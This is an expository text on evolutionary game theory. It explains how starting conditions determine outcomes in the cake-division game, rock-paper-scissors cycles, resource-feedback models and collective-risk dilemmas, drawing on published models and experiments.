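The area of a basin is a probability only if all starting states are equally likely. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, state this condition when they discuss Skyrms's result. The 72% figure comes from choosing points uniformly from the triangle. If one instead chooses the share of fair players uniformly between 0% and 100%, then divides the rest at a uniformly random point between modest and greedy, the method seems equally neutral but produces fair division about 85% of the time. If every population starts with 5% fair players and the rest are divided in the same way, the figure is about 3%.

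The last case is a natural one if equal sharing was once a new idea. Which case is right depends on how people behaved before the norm existed, and we cannot learn that from the game. Skyrms accepts that early states are considerably uncertain. He holds that proving an equilibrium locally stable explains only how it could have arisen. To come close to explaining why it had to arise, one must show that every starting point leads to it. He says the explanatory power of the version with random meetings is not impressive.

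Rare mistakes can also remove the dependence on the start, as they did in the stag hunt, and Young proved that fair division is the stochastically stable outcome of this game. But the wait for enough mistakes is again a problem. Among 10,000 people at the four-six outcome, about 3,333 demand six dimes. Demanding five pays better than demanding four only when fewer than 2,000 people demand six, so 1,334 of those demanding six would have to switch to five by mistake at the same time. Alexander and Skyrms do not find this explanation of fair division compelling.

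Basin sizes also depend on which strategies the modeller includes. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, add Mix, a strategy that demands 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. In a population that plays Mix, a fair player earns 1/4 while the others earn 1/3, so a few fair newcomers cannot get established. Mix can also resist small groups of purely modest or purely greedy players. The three-demand model therefore leaves out a rival to fair division, and Barrett and colleagues say they can't settle which of the two is more robust.

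Other additions make the starting point matter less. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell has selection act on preferences instead of demands. Some players care only about their own share, while others also dislike inequality, and pairs learn how to bargain over many rounds. Players who dislike inequality take over from any starting point that includes them. This happens under any rule that makes preferences with higher material payoffs grow faster, but it depends on the particular way people learn within their lifetimes.

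### Who would choose to meet whom?

D'Arms and colleagues direct most of their criticism at the assumption that players tend to meet others who use the same strategy. Relatives may behave alike and meet often, but Skyrms wants his explanation to cover learning and deliberate choice as well as inheritance. If people can influence whom they meet, only fair players have a reason to seek out others who play as they do, because modest players earn the same whoever they meet and greedy players earn nothing from each other.

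D'Arms and colleagues simulated a finite population in which only fair players met their own kind more often than chance, with e = 0.2, and the unfair outcome became stable again. Without extra meetings between greedy players, the population settles back at half modest and half greedy. A rare fair newcomer then meets a fair player 20% of the time and a modest one 40% of the time, so it gets an average of 0.30 of the cake, less than the 1/3 that everyone else gets.

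When greedy players also avoided each other, the basin of the unfair outcome grew by about 67%. It grew by roughly another 13% when being choosy about partners reduced a player's payoff. This is a serious problem for an explanation that relies on e = 0.2 for everyone. Barrett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking whom each type would want to meet, since greedy players would look for modest ones.

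Alexander and Skyrms give a better reason why players with the same strategy would meet each other: people often deal with their neighbours and copy them. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player divided ten dimes with each of eight neighbours, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. In every run where it failed, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players had started with the fair strategy.

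Another set of simulations checked whether the copying rule was responsible by giving each player a new random set of "neighbours" every generation. Fair division then won only 6,833 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,972 when neighbours stayed the same. A gentler copying rule made little difference in either case.

The result arises because groups of fair players grow at their edges. Fair players just behind the edge deal only with each other and collect 40 dimes. A player at the edge who demands six gets nothing from three fair neighbours and at most 30 dimes from the other five. Players at the edge therefore copy the fair players, and the group grows. Nobody has to recognise or seek out fair partners, so the objection about motives does not apply. The model does assume that people can't move to find more modest neighbours.

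### The same start under a different learning rule

Under best-response dynamics, people work out which strategy is best against the current population instead of copying others who do well. At every moment, a small fraction of the population switches to the best strategy, while all the others shrink at the same relative rate. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) compares this rule with the replicator equation. The basins are identical when a single population has two strategies, as in the stag hunt. With three strategies, the one with the second-highest payoff can grow under the replicator equation but always shrinks under best-response dynamics.

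In the cake game, switching from copying success to choosing best responses changes the outcome for about 14% of starting points. The fair basin shrinks from 72% of the triangle to 7/12, or about 58%. For example, a population with 19% fair players and equal numbers of modest and greedy ones ends up all fair if people copy success, but half modest and half greedy if they choose best responses.

Golman and Page show that the disagreement can be almost total. One version of their game has these payoffs:

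| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earns | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| B earns | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| C earns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All-A and all-B are both stable. If a third of the population plays each strategy, A earns −1.4 on average, B earns about −39.7 and C earns 0.

Under best-response dynamics, people switch to C. A and B shrink by the same proportion, so A keeps losing money to B and never becomes the best choice. But C does not last, because B earns 2 against it. Once A falls below 1.6% of the population, B faces almost no danger, so it becomes the best response and everyone switches to it.

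Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average, which is about −13.7. A loses money, but far less than the average, so it spreads. B collapses almost immediately. Without B, A earns more than C as long as A makes up over a sixth of the population, so everyone ends up playing A.

The general version replaces 5 with a number N: A earns −N against B and −1/N against C, and B earns 2 − N³ against A. If N is greater than 2 and A and B both start with shares above 1/N, the two learning rules always lead to different outcomes. Such starts make up (1 − 2/N)² of the triangle, which is 36% when N = 5 and 96% when N = 100. As N grows, the proportion of starts from which the rules lead to the same outcome shrinks towards zero.

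Golman and Page admit that these three-strategy games are unlikely to arise in the real world. They also prove that such extreme disagreement can occur only if strategies that can resist newcomers up to some fixed share, however large N becomes, are almost never the best response at the start. The cake game doesn't meet this condition, since being fair is already the best response in a large part of the triangle.

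A version of the stag hunt with four strategies is easier to relate to real behaviour. Hare hunters always earn 2. Stag hunters earn N + 1 with each other and 1 otherwise. Predators earn N² from naive players, who lose the same amount, and neither earns anything from anyone else. When N is large, best-response dynamics first draw people into predation. By the time naive players are too rare to be worth exploiting, too few stag hunters are left for stag hunting to beat hare hunting, and hare hunting takes over. Under the replicator equation, the predators' gains and their victims' losses cancel out in the average payoff, so stag hunters keep earning more than average and take over from almost every starting point.

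A population may also contain both kinds of learner, or people who switch between the two rules. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) constructs a game with five strategies in which copying in proportion to success leads from almost every starting point to one equilibrium, and copying only the best-paid strategy leads from almost every starting point to another. When people use both rules, almost every starting point leads to a third equilibrium that neither rule would normally reach alone. This happens even if they use one of the rules very rarely, provided the payoffs are extreme enough.

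## Rock-paper-scissors and a shared resource: when the start decides the cycle

In the stag hunt and the cake game, the strategy mix eventually settles, but in rock-paper-scissors it may keep changing forever. Whenever one strategy becomes common, the strategy that beats it starts to do better, so the population cycles through the three. Depending on the payoffs, the starting mix may permanently determine the size of these swings or have almost no lasting effect.

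### A product that never changes

Suppose a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Let x, y and z be the shares of the population that play rock, paper and scissors. Rock players beat scissors and lose to paper, so they earn z − y on average. The population average is zero, because every win has a matching loss. The replicator equation becomes

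dx/dt = x(z − y), dy/dt = y(x − z), dz/dt = z(y − x).

The three growth rates, z − y, x − z and y − x, add up to zero. A product grows at the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so the product xyz never changes. A population can therefore only reach mixes with the same product as its starting mix. These mixes form a closed curve around the point of equal shares, where the product has its highest value, 1/27 or about 0.037.

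Two starting mixes give these results:

| Starting shares (rock, paper, scissors) | Product | Range of each share | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.036 | 27% to 40% | 11.0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.008 | 3.4% to 80% | 14.9 |

These are neutral cycles. The second population will always have wider and slower swings than the first, and if a group of newcomers pushes it onto another curve, it stays there.

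The long-run averages are the same from any start that includes all three strategies, though, so measuring only averages would not reveal the path dependence. Over a full cycle, the share of rock returns to its initial value, so its growth rate, z − y, must average zero. Paper and scissors therefore have the same average share. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so each strategy averages one third.

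### When a win pays more or less than a loss costs

Now let a win pay w while a loss still costs 1. The growth rate of the product xyz is no longer zero but

(w − 1) × ½[(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²].

The squares are all zero only at equal shares, so everywhere else the sign depends on w.

If w is greater than 1, the product rises to its maximum, and every population that starts with all three strategies ends up with equal shares. At w = 2, a population near that point loses about 70% of its remaining swing in each round, so the effect of the initial mix soon disappears.

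If w is less than 1, the product falls towards zero and the population spirals outwards towards a heteroclinic cycle that links all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors. At w = 0.5, each stay near one of these states lasts about twice as long as the one before, so the latest stay takes up about half of the total time so far. As Hofbauer and Sigmund note, the long-run averages need not settle down in this case. Every starting mix of all three strategies, except equal shares, leads to the same cycle, but the mix still affects the timing. If one population's first stay is a day longer than another's, its next stay is about two days longer, and the one after that about four.

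The stakes can differ among the three strategies. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a general test that compares the product of the three prizes with the product of the three losses. The population converges if the product of the prizes is larger and spirals outwards if the product of the losses is larger. It stays on an orbit determined by its starting mix only if the two products are equal.

Male side-blotched lizards play a version of this game. Aggressive males outcompete males that guard their females, sneaky males mate in the aggressive males' territories, and guarding males keep the sneaky ones away. According to the review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, the frequencies of the three types oscillate with a period of about six years, and the swings seem to shrink slightly. That would fit a prize for winning that is larger than the loss from losing, in which case the effect of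 the starting mix is slowly fading. But payoffs estimated in the field reproduce the oscillation only roughly, so this is weak evidence for any of the three regimes.

### Mutation and chance

Small changes to the model destroy neutral cycles. Suppose players of each strategy switch at random to each of the other two at a low rate, which biologists would call mutation. In the zero-sum game, any mutation, however rare, leads the population to equal shares of the three strategies from every starting mix.

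When losses outweigh prizes, mutation has a different effect. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) shows that the heteroclinic cycle exists only without mutation, and that the model with mutation can have a stable limit cycle. *Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance* (2017) describes a critical mutation rate below which populations spiral away from equal shares and towards a single closed orbit. At w = 0.5, the critical rate works out to 1/36, or about 2.8% per unit of time. Below it, populations that started with very different mixes of strategies end up in the same cycle and differ only in timing.

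Chance also removes the lasting effect of the start. In a finite population playing the zero-sum game, random births and deaths push the population from one closed orbit to another, and *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* finds that the drift is outwards on average. Calculating the equation in large steps has the same effect. If the population is 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors, and one step advances the equation by a tenth of a unit, as in the silver town, paper grows by 7% and scissors shrink by 7%. The product of the three shares, which should stay constant, is multiplied by 1.07 × 0.93, or 0.9951. After enough such steps, a computer would show a spiral that isn't in the equation.

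### A resource that changes with the players

Two strategies are enough for a cycle if the players' behaviour also changes their surroundings. In a tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource each gain by overusing it, although they would all be better off if everyone held back. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, let the resource alter the payoffs. The state is a pair: the share x of cooperators and the condition n of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). The equations are

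ε dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of cooperators − payoff of defectors),

dn/dt = n(1 − n) × (θx − (1 − x)).

Cooperators restore the resource and defectors degrade it. θ is the ratio of the restoration rate to the degradation rate, and ε is how fast the resource changes relative to the mix of strategies.

In the main example, when the resource is depleted, a cooperator earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector earns 3 and 0 against the same opponents. When the resource is full, a cooperator earns 3 and 0, and a defector earns 5 and 1. At levels in between, the payoffs are averages weighted by n. The advantage of cooperating is (1 + x)(1 − 2n), so cooperators do better than defectors whenever the resource is less than half full. With θ = 2, the resource improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

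Suppose the resource is depleted and cooperators are rare. Cooperators then do better than defectors, so they spread, and once they make up more than a third of the population, the resource recovers. When it is more than half full, defectors do better and spread. Once cooperators fall below a third, the resource declines and the cycle begins again. Models in which free-riding raises the risk of a shared disaster contain a similar loop.

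Like zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, this example has a conserved quantity:

[n(1 − n)]^(1/ε) × x(1 − x)/(1 + x)².

With ε = 0.1, if 40% of the population cooperates at first and the resource is 45% full, the share of cooperators varies between 20% and 50% forever, and the resource level between about 45% and 55%. If 70% cooperate at first and the resource is 30% full, the share of cooperators varies between 1.3% and 95%, and the resource level between 27% and 73%. The second population starts with more cooperators but repeatedly comes close to losing all of them.

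### Leading and following

The neutral cycles depend on a symmetry in those payoffs. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes the general case using four incentives. When the resource is full, a person may gain by defecting while everyone else cooperates (leading a gold rush) or by defecting when everyone else already does (following one). When the resource is depleted, a person may gain by being the first to cooperate (leading an environmental movement) or by cooperating when everyone else already does (following one).

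Suppose all four are positive. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the product of the two incentives to follow is larger than the product of the two incentives to lead:

- If the incentives to follow have the larger product, the population approaches a heteroclinic cycle, with longer and longer stays near four extremes: cooperators with a full resource, defectors with a full resource, defectors with a depleted one and cooperators with a depleted one.
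- If the incentives to lead have the larger product, every mixed start leads to the same stable mixture and an intermediate resource.
- If the products are equal, as in the example (1 × 2 for both), each start keeps its own orbit.

Incentives to lead draw the population away from an extreme, as the prizes do in rock-paper-scissors, and incentives to follow draw it towards the next one, as the losses do. The speeds of restoration and degradation cancel out over a full round, so changing ε or θ does not change which of the three cases applies.

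The start therefore determines the size of the swings only if two products are exactly equal, which is unlikely in nature. Weitz and colleagues also find a case in which feedback removes path dependence. Suppose that, when the resource is depleted, cooperation does better than defection only if enough others cooperate. If the resource stayed depleted, this would be a stag hunt, and the start would decide the outcome. With feedback, every mixed start in their simulations leads to universal defection and a depleted resource. A highly cooperative population restores the resource, but defection then does better than cooperation. Defectors take over and deplete the resource again, and too few cooperators remain to begin another recovery.

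### When the resource has dynamics of its own

In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the resource changes only because of what people do, and it heads for one extreme or the other. Fish stocks also grow back by themselves, and pollution decays. Tilman and colleagues model such resources. For a pollutant that decays at a rate of 1, their equation is

dn/dt = ε(x − n),

where n is now the quality of the environment and x is the share of people with low emissions, who can be called cooperators. If behaviour stopped changing, the environment would settle at a quality that matches the share of cooperators.

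In one of their examples, the incentives to lead and follow a gold rush are 2 and 1, and the incentives to lead and follow an environmental movement are 1 and 3. The incentives to follow have the larger product, 3 against 2, so with the resource of Weitz and colleagues, the population would approach a heteroclinic cycle however fast the environment responds. With the pollutant, populations settle at about 58% cooperators if the environment's speed, ε, is above a critical value of about 0.065. If it is lower, they approach a stable limit cycle, so the start affects only the timing.

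The environment's speed matters because extra cooperators have two opposing effects on this mixture. They make cooperating slightly more rewarding for others, which pushes the population further from the mixture. They also improve the environment, which makes defecting more rewarding and pulls the population back. If the environment changes quickly, it corrects the imbalance before it has grown much, but if it changes slowly, the population can overshoot.

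Tilman and colleagues also reconcile the two models. They imagine an environment of many parts, such as individual fish that hide or come out depending on how predators feed. If every part switches at exactly the same share of cooperators, this gives the model of Weitz and colleagues. If the switching points differ at all, whether the population oscillates again depends on the relative speed, which is a good reason to treat the result that speed doesn't matter as a special case.

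The payoffs can also prevent cycles. In the simplest fishery model of Tilman and colleagues, fishers never cycle between overfishing and restraint. The profit from fishing harder depends on the number of fish and not directly on how many others fish hard, so leading a change pays the same as following one. If low-effort fishing leaves enough fish to make a profit and high-effort fishing doesn't, the population settles at a stable mixture at every speed. Letting prices fall as the catch grows didn't produce cycles either. Cycles appeared when fishers became more efficient at whichever method was more common, since this adds a reason to follow.

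The system is bistable when no one gains by being the first to defect in an all-cooperator population with a good environment, or the first to cooperate in an all-defector population with a poor one. Both states are then stable, and the starting pair (x, n) decides which one the population reaches.

In another example, only one of the incentives to lead is positive. The incentive is −1/8 for leading a gold rush, 4 for following one, 2 for leading an environmental movement and 1 for following one. Because leading a gold rush brings a loss, universal cooperation is always stable. If the environment's speed, ε, is above about 0.26, the other stable outcome is a mixture with 41% cooperators. At somewhat lower speeds, a limit cycle replaces the mixture, so the start decides whether the population ends up cooperating fully or cycling indefinitely. If the environment is slower still, the limit cycle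 disappears and every mixed start leads to universal cooperation, presumably because the swings grow wide enough to cross the basin boundary. A population with the same payoffs and the same start can therefore settle at a mixture, cycle or cooperate fully, depending only on how quickly the environment responds.

### Thresholds created by feedback

In the resource example of Weitz and colleagues, cooperating gives the higher payoff when the resource is poor. If it instead gives the higher payoff when the resource is rich, the feedback reinforces whatever the population is already doing. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, study an environment whose quality always equals the current share of cooperators, x. Suppose the payoff from cooperating is 1 higher than from defecting in a perfect environment and 1 lower in a ruined one, whatever the other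 player does. The advantage of cooperating is then 2x − 1. A population that starts with 60% cooperators becomes fully cooperative, while one that starts with 40% ends up with none. If the environment had stayed perfect, both would have become fully cooperative.

Bistability can also arise when good conditions favour defection. In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) give every link between two players its own environment, either rich or depleted. Links between cooperators tend to become rich, which favours defection, while links between defectors tend to become depleted, which favours cooperation. When everyone is linked to everyone else, Betz and colleagues find that bistability between full cooperation and full defection is common across the switching probabilities they tested, even though this feedback seems likely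 to pull the population back from both extremes.

This happens because links keep switching, so neither an all-defector nor an all-cooperator population is ever completely rich or completely depleted. In one of their settings, 30% of the links in an all-defector population are rich at any time, and defectors earn 0.60 on average. A lone cooperator earns about 0.57, so cooperation can't get started. In an all-cooperator population, cooperators earn about 3.55 and a lone defector about 3.47. These margins are narrow, and the result could easily change with the payoffs, which Betz and colleagues did not vary.

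In simulations of this setting with 1,000 players, all linked to one another, populations that started with 20% cooperators or fewer moved to full defection, and those that started with 40% or more moved to full cooperation. At 30%, chance strongly influenced the outcome. This dependence on the start disappeared in sparser networks. When each of 10,000 players had just ten randomly chosen neighbours, cooperation increased from every start tried, even 1%. With four neighbours, populations moved towards an intermediate level of cooperation.

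When links updated much more slowly, the equations for the fully linked population predicted a limit cycle. The simulated populations all started with half the players cooperating, but within one cycle each had lost either its cooperators or its defectors. The predicted cycle passes so close to full cooperation and full defection that chance can easily eliminate the rarer strategy.

### How many outcomes are possible?

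Working out every orbit is impractical in a game with many strategies, so a simpler tool is the preference graph. Each point in the graph is one combination of choices, such as "buyer carries silver, seller accepts shells". An arrow joins two combinations that differ in one player's choice and points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations that players can move between by following arrows but can never leave. It may contain only one combination.

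*What preferences can* (2026) gives small examples of sink equilibria. A coordination game like the one between buyers and sellers has two, one for each matching choice. A prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. In a two-strategy zero-sum game where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, the arrows form a loop through all four combinations, and the whole loop is the sink equilibrium.

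An attractor is a smallest possible set of states that draws in all nearby populations, such as a stable equilibrium or a stable limit cycle. Every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium, so the number of sink equilibria is an upper limit on the number of attractors. A computer can find sink equilibria easily. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproves the conjecture that each sink equilibrium corresponds to exactly one attractor, even for two-player games.

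Each step in the graph changes only one player's choice, but in the replicator equation both groups change together, so they can drift into mixes that include a combination outside the sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that in two-player games this can break the correspondence only if the graph contains a particular local pattern, in which players at one corner of the sink equilibrium gain on balance by moving away. Zero-sum games never contain this pattern, so the correspondence holds for them. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) adds that if a sink equilibrium is a single loop, the loop is an attractor, so populations that start close enough to it end up cycling.

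The graph doesn't show which starts lead to which attractor. The buyers and sellers have two sink equilibria, but finding the curve that separates their basins requires the payoffs and the equations. The graph also gives no information about neutral cycles. When two groups play zero-sum rock-paper-scissors against each other, the only sink equilibrium contains all nine combinations, because no smaller set attracts nearby populations. Each start still has its own lasting effect.

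### When a tiny error in the start grows

The orbits of a single population playing rock-paper-scissors are regular, so a small error in measuring the start causes only a modest error in a forecast. A small error can matter much more when two players each adjust their own mix in response to the other's. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) describes a 2002 discovery by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, who let ties slightly favour one player at the other's expense, which keeps the game zero-sum. The orbits are regular when the payoff for a tie is zero, but with any other tie payoff some starts lead to chaos, in which tiny differences grow until the two paths no longer resemble each other.

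In a chaotic region, small measurement errors ruin the long-run forecast from almost any starting point, not just from those near a basin boundary. If an error grew tenfold every 50 rounds, for example, measuring the start ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only 50 rounds.

Chaotic and regular orbits are also finely interwoven in this game, so one generally can't tell in advance which kind a given start will produce. But the start fixes the value of a conserved quantity, which limits the states the players can reach even when their path is unpredictable.

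Chaos can also arise from sources other than the tie payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund report chaotic attractors in simulations of the replicator equation with four strategies. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, find that ordinary rock-paper-scissors becomes chaotic when three populations all play one another, though it is not chaotic with one or two. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, two learners gradually forget old results, and chaos occurs over a significant range of tie payoffs.

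The overall pattern of the orbits can still be predictable when the path isn't. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) tests a method that reconstructs a game's equations from a small amount of data. For the game with uneven ties, the researchers compared where orbits of the true and reconstructed equations crossed a slice through the space of states. The two patterns of crossings were almost indistinguishable.

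## Averting a shared disaster when the risk is fixed

A population that must avert a shared disaster can behave like both the stag hunters and the Hawks and Doves. If too few people contribute at the start, contributing dies out, as stag hunting does when too few hunt stag. If enough people contribute at the start, the population settles at a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders.

Suppose households on a flood plain are sorted at random into groups of size N = 6, and each group needs a levee. Each household has an endowment of b = 100 and can contribute at a cost of c = 10. If a group reaches its target of at least M = 3 contributors, the levee holds and everyone keeps what they have. If it doesn't, a flood wipes out the whole group's endowments with probability r. This is a collective-risk game.

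### When one contribution decides the outcome

A household's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other five contribute. With fewer than two, the levee fails anyway, and with more than two, it holds anyway. If a share x of the population contributes, the probability that two particular neighbours contribute and the other three don't is x²(1 − x)³. There are ten ways to choose the two, so the chance of being decisive is 10x²(1 − x)³. For any group size and target it is

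Γ(x) = C(N − 1, M − 1) × x^(M − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − M),

where C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 contributors from the other N − 1 members.

A decisive contribution saves rb on average, which gives the advantage of contributing that Liu and colleagues use, Γ(x)rb − c.

For the levee, the chance of being decisive is about 2% when 5% of households contribute, 35% when 40% do, and less than 1% when 90% do. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, prove that this chance, Γ(x), has a single peak, at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1), whenever the target is more than one contributor and less than the whole group. Contributing therefore breaks even at two shares of contributors if the peak is high enough, and at none if it is too low. The lower share is the basin boundary, and the upper one is stable because contributing has the higher payoff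 between the two shares, while above the upper share too many levees hold without the extra contribution.

### How the risk sets the threshold

Contributing is worthwhile when Γ(x), the chance of being decisive, is greater than c/(rb). Contributing to the levee costs a tenth of the endowment, so this chance must exceed 10% if a flood is certain (r = 1) and 20% if r = 0.5. A higher risk makes a decisive contribution worth more, so contributing is worthwhile even when few others contribute and the chance of being decisive is small. A higher risk also raises the upper share, because contributing remains worthwhile for longer as contributors become common.

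| Risk r | Starting share needed | Share at the stable mixture | Groups that meet the target there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no share is enough | – | – |
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| 1 | 12% | 74% | 95% |

The chance that one player's contribution is decisive never exceeds 34.56%, so when the risk is below about 0.29, contributing dies out whatever the initial share of contributors. Just above that risk, the outcome depends heavily on the initial share. At a risk of r = 0.3, a population that starts with 30% contributors loses them all, while one that starts with 40% keeps them.

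A higher risk can leave people better off. At the stable mixture, households keep 83 on average when r = 0.3 and 88 when r = 1, because many more levees hold. But if nobody contributes, they keep 70 at the lower risk and nothing at the higher one.

Santos and Pacheco also show that a more demanding target makes cooperation harder to start but more widespread once it exists. With a certain flood, the levee game gives these results:

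| Contributors needed out of six | Starting share needed | Share at the stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any above zero | 37% |
| 2 | 2% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 74% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% |
| 5 | 43% | 98% |
| 6 | 63% | 100% |

If all six households must contribute, none can free-ride on a successful group, and the game is a six-player stag hunt. If one contributor is enough, there is no threshold, because the first household to contribute is certain to meet the target by itself.

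### What laboratory groups did

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the game in a 2008 paper, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, which reports an experiment with students. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each round. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept what they had left. Otherwise they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

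Half of the groups met the target when the risk was 90%, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. These results broadly follow the incentives. A student who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each student keeps €4 on average at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%.

The failures fit the theory less well. Most of the high-risk groups that failed came close to the target, which was the worst outcome because they had paid nearly the full amount and still faced the loss. The replicator equation predicts that a failing population will stop contributing, but these students played only once, so they could not learn from a failure or copy a more successful group. Students also contributed considerable sums at a risk of 10%, when paying nothing was best for everyone. The experiment is good evidence that a higher risk promotes cooperation, but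 it didn't test the threshold, because the experimenters did not vary how many people contributed at the start.

Success rates can also differ when the expected loss is the same. *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer et al., 2025) reports a similar game in which groups that missed the target lost exactly 90% of their remaining money, instead of facing a 90% chance of losing everything. Of 17 groups, 15 met the target. The stakes were also €10 per person instead of €40, and contributions bought real carbon emission certificates, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Adding a separate 20% chance of losing everything, whatever the group did, had no clear effect on how many groups succeeded.

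### Small groups and large groups

Santos and Pacheco compared groups of 4 to 48 in a population of 50 and found that contributors were more common when groups were small, whether each group needed two contributors or half its members to contribute.

The effect on the threshold depends on which of these rules applies. Take a very large population with a certain disaster and a cost of a tenth of the endowment:

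| Group size | Contributors needed | Starting share needed | Share at the stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 12 | 2 | 1% | 29% |
| 12 | 6 | 27% | 65% |

A larger group makes it easier to start cooperating if the target stays at two contributors, because two are easier to find among twelve people than among four. But if the target grows with the group, starting becomes much harder, and the lowest risk at which cooperation can survive rises from about 0.23 in groups of 4 to 0.42 in groups of 12 and 0.86 in groups of 48. In a large group, one person's contribution rarely decides whether the group reaches the target, so each person has less reason to contribute.

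Santos and Pacheco conclude that agreements among small groups of countries may do more for the climate than world summits. This conclusion goes well beyond the model. The share of contributors exaggerates the advantage of small groups, since 91% of the groups of 12 meet the target in both versions, compared with 97% of the groups of 4. More importantly, each group in the model has its own target and its own disaster, so a group that succeeds is safe even if all the others fail, whereas a region that cuts its emissions can still be harmed if other regions don't cut theirs.

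Group sizes can also vary, as in a network where a few people belong to many groups and most belong to a few. When the risk is high, this variation raises the share of contributors at the stable mixture and slightly widens the range of starting mixes that lead to it. If the target is the same for every group, the large groups around well-connected people reach it easily. Well-connected people who contribute then do well, and members of smaller groups copy them.

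### When chance carries a population over the threshold

In a small population, random events can make up for an unfavourable start. Santos and Pacheco modelled 50 people who revise their strategies one at a time. Usually the person compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and tends to copy whoever is doing better, but 1% of the time they switch strategy regardless of payoffs. When the risk is high, the population spends most of its time with a majority of contributors, wherever it began. Santos and Pacheco say this makes the threshold irrelevant.

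Their settings make the crossing easy. In groups of six that need three contributors, with disaster certain if they fall short, contributing becomes the better choice once 8 of the 50 people contribute. Starting from none, the population reaches that number after about 2,000 revisions on average, or 40 per person. If random switches are ten times rarer, it takes about 39,000 revisions. As in the stag hunt, the starting mix matters for much longer when random switches are rare or the population is large.

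### Contributing over several rounds

In the replicator model, players choose only once, while Milinski's students had ten rounds to watch each other. In 1960 Thomas Schelling argued that splitting a large contribution into small instalments helps because each side can then test the other's good faith at little risk.

Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, tested this idea in a game for two players. The players must together contribute as much as one player's whole endowment, or lose what they have left with probability r. In the one-round version, a player can give nothing, half or everything. Fair sharers, who give half, can take over only if r is above 0.5. If everyone else is a defector, who gives nothing, fair sharers must also start as a fraction of the population above (1 − r)/r, which is 25% at a risk of 0.8 and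 11% at 0.9.

At r = 1 this threshold disappears, while the levee game still had one at 12%. When disaster is certain, a wasted contribution here costs the player nothing, because it comes out of money the player would have lost anyway. The levee builders pay for a wasted contribution on top of losing their endowment.

With two rounds, a player can give up to half the endowment in each and respond in the second round to what the other player did in the first. Hilbe and colleagues followed the replicator equation from 20,000 random starting mixes. At a risk of 0.8, 63% of these mixes led to cooperation in the one-round game, compared with more than 95% in the two-round game.

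The improvement depends on conditional cooperators, who give nothing in the first round and give half in the second if the other player has already given. Among defectors they never give, so they earn the same as defectors and can persist. Early contributors give half in the first round and nothing in the second. At a risk of 0.8, an early contributor keeps 10% of the endowment on average when paired with a defector and 50% when paired with a conditional cooperator, while defectors keep 20% with either. If a few early contributors appear, they therefore spread when more than a quarter of the population cooperates conditionally. Conditional cooperators then do better than defectors too, because they reach the target whenever they meet an early contributor.

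Once cooperation is established, contributions shift to later rounds because players who wait are harder to exploit. In the two-round game, this happens at risks above roughly two thirds. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, found the same delay in simulations of Milinski's ten-round game. At high risk, the most successful players gave nothing in the first half and their fair share in the second. Students in experiments also delayed, but less than such simulations predict.

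In six-round simulations by Hilbe and colleagues at a risk of 0.8, pairs almost always met the target and groups of 12 typically failed. More rounds helped large groups but didn't guarantee success, since some groups of six still failed with 12 rounds and a risk close to 1.

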